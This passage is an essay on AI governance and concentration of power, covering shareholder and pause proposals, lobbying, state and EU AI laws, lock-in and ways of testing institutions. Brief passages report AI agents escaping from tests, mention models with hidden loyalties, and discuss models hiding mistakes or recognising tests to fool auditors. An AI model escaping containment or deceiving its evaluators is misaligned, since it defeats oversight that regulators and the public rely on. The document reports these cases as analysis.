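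Britain has been in a partnership like this before. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to work together on the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law barring American officials from sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain. Bostrom cites the wartime agreement as an example of how short-lived American commitments can be.

### Shares instead of a treaty

Bostrom would rather rely on property law, which courts and investors already know how to use. His proposal is close to the present system, in which companies build AI and governments regulate them. The main changes would be that people everywhere could buy shares, and that the host government would promise not to seize the company or force foreigners to sell. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20% each. Owning shares would give an American senator a reason to oppose nationalising the company and a Chinese state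 fund a reason not to sabotage it.

An unhappy shareholder could sell, but selling wouldn't protect a country from the company's AI. Buying shares might not bring much influence either. Bostrom illustrates how a company might separate profits from control by describing three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company had a billion one-vote shares and gave its founders a million 1,000-vote shares, the founders would have half the votes with about 0.1% of the shares. Ideally, he would like both votes and profits to be widely spread.

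He expects events to move too fast for ordinary regulation, so officials might have to work inside the company. Foreign countries could hold keys to its data centres to stop the host government from seizing the company. Suppose nine countries had keys and the computers ran only while at least four of those countries kept sending a signal. Shutting the company down would then require any six of them to stop signalling.

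These protections make it hard for a government to seize the company, but they also make it hard to stop a chief executive who is planning to take power. Bostrom sees an advantage in having both a strong company and a strong government, since each could block the other. This check would fail if they worked together, and nonplus considers an alliance between an elected leader and a top AI company one of the two most likely routes to rule by a tiny group. Bostrom isn't very confident in his model and intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

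### What a monopoly would gain and lose

A project with no close rivals could stop for three months to investigate a worrying test result, while a company whose rivals are a month behind would lose its lead if it did the same. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time would be hugely valuable, and that a single project could also protect its model from theft more easily.

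But a single project would remove the competitors who might expose its managers or resist them. Suppose five companies are racing, and each has an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe through carelessness. The chance that at least one does is about 18%. If one careful project would cut this to 2%, it would be safer only if its monopoly raised the chance of an equally bad seizure of power by less than about 16 percentage points. Nobody knows well how much a single project would change either risk, and people who fear misaligned AI more than dictators will tend to favour the monopoly.

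Forethought proposes reducing the danger by having several democracies share control. Each would fear domination by the others and demand safeguards, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. This is a good argument for sharing control among allies rather than giving it to a single government, but it is weaker if one ally has a majority of the votes.

A joint project wouldn't end the race by itself either. The Soviet Union set up its own satellite network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Bostrom points out that any of these projects would become a monopoly only if other countries also agreed to close their own. He adds that if China and the United States were willing to do that, they might accept his model as readily as a joint one. He concedes, though, that some countries might trust an intergovernmental project more than an American company.

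Forethought's plan might make AGI arrive sooner. To get decisively ahead, its project would train models with perhaps three or ten times as much computing power as anyone would otherwise use. The author would accept earlier AGI in exchange for more power to stop and start AI development. That would be a bad trade if the project got ahead and its members then couldn't agree to stop.

### The case for a pause

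Dickens wants the major countries to sign a treaty against building dangerous AI. Many supporters of a pause want time to solve alignment, but he thinks there would be good reasons to pause even if alignment were solved, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence could still become a dictator. He also wishes people could vote on whether companies may build superintelligence.

His argument makes it harder to say when the pause should end. A pause to solve alignment could end when AI systems passed agreed safety tests. But no test can show that a constitution will restrain someone with a superintelligence, so a pause that waited for proof would never end. Governments could instead ban the most dangerous development for ten years and let the ban lapse unless two-thirds of them renewed it. They would need a plan for those years, such as giving courts and legislatures strong AI of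 their own.

Waiting would also do harm. Suppose a five-year pause delayed medical advances that would save a million lives a year. Five million people would die as a result. Counting only lives, the pause would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than about 0.06 percentage points, which is a small reduction to anyone who takes extinction seriously. Dickens's case is harder to calculate because he also worries about dictatorship, which people could survive.

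Critics of a pause also worry that it would concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI will spread slowly like earlier technologies, argue that limiting who can build it would leave the market in fewer hands and make AI's ordinary dangers worse. If they are right about the speed, a pause would delay useful products and protect the companies already ahead.

### Plan A and the first talks

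Plan A, which the blog Astral Codex Ten introduced to its readers in 2026, describes how a slowdown might happen. In its scenario, several alarming advances convince the US government that AI is getting out of control, and countries then negotiate a slower pace. The plan is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and it depends on governments making good decisions under pressure.

Whoever sets the permitted speed could favour friendly companies, or keep AI scarce so that its owners could charge more. Officials looking for secret data centres would also need powers of search and arrest, which a government could use against its critics. The treaty could reduce this danger by limiting inspections to very large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors from rival countries could also check one another's work.

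People who expect slow progress might accept a treaty that took effect only if AI pushed, for example, economic growth above 10% a year or unemployment above 20%. If they were right, the treaty would have almost no effect on them. But AI could help someone seize power before it changed growth or unemployment much.

A slower pace also gained support inside the industry. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Such evaluators can warn that a company is moving too fast but can't necessarily stop it. Companies that agreed to delay products might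 also break competition law, so they would probably need governments to approve the agreement.

Governments had only begun to talk. After Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". These don't limit what either country can build, but they could make a later agreement easier. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles. If superintelligence is only a few years away, a treaty that took another nine years would come too late.

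### Time to decide what the future should be

Some philosophers want a much longer delay before humanity makes choices it can't reverse. Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose a "long reflection", a period in which people are safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good future would be. MacAskill has written that it would be worth spending many centuries on this before spreading to other stars or making any set of values permanent.

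Goldstein and Salib object that a society can't stay the same while it deliberates. At 3% growth a year, an economy would be about 370 times as large after 200 years (they say roughly 360). They argue that growth on that scale would transform the society preparing for change, so a 200-year reflection would have to block even modest growth. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the same expansion would take about 23 years.

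A defender could reply that the reflection only needs to prevent irreversible steps. Since 1961 the Antarctic Treaty has stopped countries from making new territorial claims in Antarctica, while the world economy has grown several times over. A similar treaty could forbid claims to other star systems without stopping people on Earth from getting richer. This reply is weaker for AI, because building superintelligence could be both the main source of growth and the irreversible step.

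Goldstein and Salib also wonder what the proposal would add. Democracies have been arguing about values and revising their conclusions for centuries, so the long reflection may already be under way. A superintelligence could perhaps do millions of years of thinking in an hour, but people would still have to decide what to do with its answer. Forcing people to obey it would be illiberal, and if the AI could only try to persuade them, they might ignore it.

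MacAskill's more recent idea, "viatopia", is a society in a good position to reach a wonderful future, even if nobody knows yet what that future should be. In *Viatopia* (2026), he suggests it would be rich, peaceful and good at making collective decisions, with a low risk of catastrophe and many options still open. He defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed best achievable future.

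Goldstein and Salib worry about the 50% threshold. In their invented comparison of democracy with a small, well-meaning group, democracy had a much higher expected value. But it was certain to achieve exactly 45% of the best possible future, just short of viatopia, and only the group had any chance of reaching viatopia. Someone who cared above all about reaching it might therefore support a coup. MacAskill's supporters could avoid this conclusion by treating viatopia as a description of a good society and still choosing whichever path had the highest expected value, which would give them little reason to prefer the group.

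## What stands in the way of building a new system in time?

Every system proposed so far would have to get past the people and institutions that hold power now. Legislatures often take years to change the rules, and officials and companies that would lose power can cause further delays. By December 2026 governments had passed several binding AI laws, but these mostly require companies to disclose risks and accidents. Even without this opposition, a system strong enough to resist a would-be dictator might be impossible to improve, and nobody can test one on a real superintelligence first.

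### Rules that change slowly

An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then ratification by 38 of the 50 states. The states ratified the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, in a record 100 days, from 23 March to 1 July 1971. The Twenty-seventh, which delays changes to congressional pay until after the next House election, took the longest, at more than 202 years. Congress sent it to the states in 1789, and they ratified it in 1992.

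The states ratified the 26th Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, in 100 days. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubled every four months, it would grow by about 80% in that time, and a country could probably cope with that. But most of the work on the amendment came earlier, as members of Congress had been proposing a lower voting age since 1942. The states also had an unusual reason to hurry. A Supreme Court ruling in December 1970 had let 18-year-olds vote for president but not for governor, so most states faced the expense of keeping two lists of voters.

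An amendment to limit a president's control of military AI would have determined opponents. Thirteen states can block any amendment, and the 13 smallest have less than 5% of the population. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026. Even if they all supported an amendment, they would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to reach two-thirds.

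Scott Alexander's AI president and constitutional limits on AI voters would both need an amendment. Most other reforms, such as giving Congress its own AI inspectors, need only an ordinary law. Passing one is still hard, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. In September 2026, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

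A law may also take effect long after it passes. California's governor signed a law on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but its ban on unregistered auditors doesn't begin until 1 January 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every four months, AI could do tasks about 128 times as long by then. The governor has since ordered officials to meet some of the law's deadlines about a year early. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and couldn't enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

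Task length is only a rough measure of how much institutions have to cope with, and a ministry may take years to adopt a model that already exists. Governments can also move quickly when they are frightened. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. But that law expanded the government's surveillance powers, and a legislature rushing to respond to an AI disaster might do the same.

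Another way to save time is to let officials act without a new law. In November 2026 experts advising California's governor recommended letting the state order a dangerous model shut down immediately and cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). Neither proposal has become law. A governor with such a power could act within hours, but he could also use it to threaten a company that refused him a favour, so companies would need a quick way to appeal to a court.

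### The people who would lose power

Reformers often need the consent of the people their reform would weaken. State legislatures used to choose US senators. The House voted in 1893 for an amendment to let the public elect them, but the Senate didn't pass one until 1911. By then many states were letting voters choose senators in practice, so the senators had less to lose.

Members of Congress have similar reasons to protect their positions today. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some Democrats who expected to lead committees in the new House lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. These Democrats may well want strict AI laws if their own committees write them.

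AI companies can lobby too. OpenAI disclosed spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Technology companies weakened California's main AI safety law before it passed in September 2025, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

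They spent far more on the 2026 midterm elections, but the money went to both sides. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for the two main networks of political committees.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
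| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

Donors gave Leading the Future $125 million, according to federal election records cited in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which also reports that half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic. Meta set up a third group, partly to fight state AI laws (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). For comparison, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee spent $166 million on the midterms, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, though not mainly on AI policy.

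The win rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. Its best-known victory was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. The Intercept found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races (HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

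Informal checks also worked on the donors. Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected strongly. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

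Money may be more useful for stopping a law than for choosing who writes it. Suppose a bill has to pass four stages and has an independent 80% chance at each, so its chance of becoming law is about 41%. Opponents who cut its chance at one stage to 40% would reduce that to about 20%. Supporters who made one stage certain would raise it only to about 51%. After the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded supporters of regulation that they would need 60 votes in the Senate.

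### What governments have built so far

The main rules in force or about to start vary a great deal in strength.

| Rule | Is it binding? | Whom it covers | When it starts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Yes | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | In force, with no fines yet |
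| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers of the most advanced models, with more duties for large ones | January 2026 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2027 | Signed, and registration is open |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Developers of the most advanced models with over $500 million in revenue | Start of 2027 | Signed |
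| White House Accord | No | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Companies are setting up controls and hiring auditors |

The European Union has the strongest powers. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

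Even these powers depend on learning what happened. In November the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents in which their agents escaped from tests, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

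Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission may open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The AI Act exempts some research, and these agents escaped during testing, so the Commission might have to show that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research.

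California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California gives them 15 days to report and New York 72 hours, while Illinois adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), New York also requires a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models a company uses internally. The summaries matter because a company could use a dangerous model for months without selling it.

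New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than a day. An EU fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost it about 11 days' revenue. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a special AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The unit could make New York's law matter more than it would through its fines alone.

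Under the White House Accord, the six companies made a nonbinding pledge to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and have a board committee read the results (CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming*). At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The Accord gives the government no way to punish a company that misses these dates.

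Federal officials have also tried to override the states' laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of which is a statute. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. In Congress, the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the leading federal bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If the bill passes in that form, states could still experiment with stricter rules.

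All of these laws target companies that build AI. The EU's act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and none of the three state laws governs how a president commands an automated army. Governments have therefore made some progress on preventing accidents but very little on preventing coups. The laws could still help indirectly, because an inspector who can examine a company's models for dangerous abilities could also check them for hidden loyalties.

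### How long could a bad system last?

People usually get another chance to fix bad institutions because rulers die and their successors disagree. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could end this by enabling lock-in, where nobody can change a set of rulers, rules or values any more. They think AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to run institutions that competently pursue them for millions or even trillions of years.

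Human institutions drift from their founders' aims because the founders can't explain everything they wanted, and later officials fill in the rest themselves. AI officials wouldn't age, and they could keep a far more complete record of the founders' wishes. If one official's values began to change, the others could replace it with an earlier copy.

Digital records can also last far longer than any single storage device. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institution keeps five copies of its rules, and that each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing a particular error in any year. Once a year, machines compare the copies and restore the majority version. The error becomes permanent only if it appears in at least three copies in the same year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of that is about 1 in 100 million each year, so the expected wait for a permanent error rises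 from about 1,000 years with one copy to about 100 million years with five.

The institution would also have to survive its enemies, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume it is dominant, meaning that nobody can challenge its military and economic power. Goldstein and Salib's reply centres on this assumption. They point out that no such institution has ever existed, and they rely on democracy's checks to stop one from forming.

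The paper also suggests that groups with different values might agree to create such an institution. Each would get part of what it wanted, and AI built to honour the bargain would enforce it. Goldstein and Salib doubt that free people would choose this, since such people already have contracts and laws that last as long as they like. Goldstein and Salib also think a liberal economy would serve people well even if people's values stopped changing, because markets satisfy selfish preferences too. They accept that this is less reassuring if a good life depends on something other than getting what one wants.

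History is weaker evidence than Goldstein and Salib suggest, because no ruler has ever had AGI. The Roman and British empires had to rely on governors and soldiers who could rebel, and AI could remove that need. An institution could also make life hopeless for millions of people without dominating the world. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s with human police and an economy much smaller than its neighbours'. But Goldstein and Salib are right that the decisive question is how one institution would defeat or absorb all the others, and the technical argument about storage doesn't explain how.

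### Should anyone make democracy permanent?

If a bad system could last forever, one defense is to make a good one permanent first. Dickens argues that making liberal democracy permanent would guard against tyranny but also block any better system. He also warns in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* that an unchangeable order to protect democracy would probably have severe unintended effects.

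Constitutions already contain rules that make it very hard for later majorities to undo what the drafters cared about, and the record of these rules is mixed. Germany's constitution, adopted after the Nazi dictatorship, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. The original US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves.

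One answer is to protect only the procedure for making changes. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution only by voting for the same change twice, with a general election in between. A party that won one landslide couldn't abolish elections before facing the voters again, but a lasting majority could still adopt a better system.

A protected procedure still has to define who takes part. If machines had permanently enforced the American election rules of 1789, women and enslaved people would never have voted. A permanent rule written today might make a similar mistake about AI systems. Designers could also disagree about what most needs protecting. Dickens wrote in a reply to a reader that the ability to vote matters much less to him than property rights and individual liberties. Someone who agreed with him might accept a court that could overrule almost any election result, while Lazar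 and Pascal would see that as the end of self-government.

### Trying out a government before relying on it

A country can't safely test its constitution on a superintelligence the way an engineer tests a bridge by loading it with trucks before it opens. If the constitution failed, people might be unable to take back control. Several weaker tests are still possible.

States can try different laws and compare the results. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and objects to a proposal in Congress that would override their AI laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", he said at a panel in December (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). From January 2027, researchers could check whether New York's 72-hour deadline uncovers incidents that California's 15-day deadline misses.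 But the same companies operate in both states, so a report to one government may alert the other and make the comparison less reliable.

Rare disasters are much harder to study this way. Suppose 50 countries adopt a safeguard that cuts the risk of a coup from 2% a year to 1%, and 50 similar countries don't. After ten years, we would expect about five coups in the first group and ten in the second, a gap that could easily be due to chance. We would need more than 20 years to be reasonably confident that the safeguard worked. By then AI might have changed so much that the result no longer applied.

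Researchers can also test whether people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of an AI model read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. Human judges who hadn't read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time after following the debate, compared with 60% for people who had only the question. This is encouraging for courts and parliaments that plan to use competing AI advisers. But the judges could have understood the story if they had read it, whereas a superintelligence might rely on reasoning that people could never follow.

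Governments could also run drills. An army could secretly send its AI systems a realistic but illegal order and see how many refused. A tax office could switch off its AI for a week to find out whether the remaining staff could still collect taxes. Simulated societies of AI agents, like those in *Democracy-in-Silico*, could reveal flaws in a constitution before anyone adopted it.

These tests are better at exposing bad designs than at proving good ones. If an auditor can't catch a weak model that hides its mistakes, she is unlikely to catch a superintelligence. If she does catch the weak model, a stronger one might still fool her or recognise the test. Even a country that gave AI authority in small steps would eventually have to let a system do something no earlier system had done.

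### What would more time change?

Extra time would help more if AI development slowed down than if it continued at the same pace. If AI stood still for ten years, governments could train auditors, finish writing their laws and repeat the drills many times. Slow institutions and weak enforcement would then be much smaller problems. Testing would improve too, but nobody could remove all the uncertainty without building the superintelligence.

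If AI kept advancing during those ten years, delay could make the political obstacles worse. OpenAI's employees could pressure Brockman because the company needed them, and voters could frighten legislators because elections still decided who held office. AI might weaken both kinds of pressure. Once one contender was clearly ahead, it would also have less reason to share power, so waiting until then would be a mistake.

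Even a pause wouldn't make powerful people willing to give up their advantages. It would give their opponents more elections in which to defeat them, but also give companies more time to lobby. The dilemma about permanence would last longest, because people could spend a century improving democracy and still not know which of its rules their descendants would want to change.
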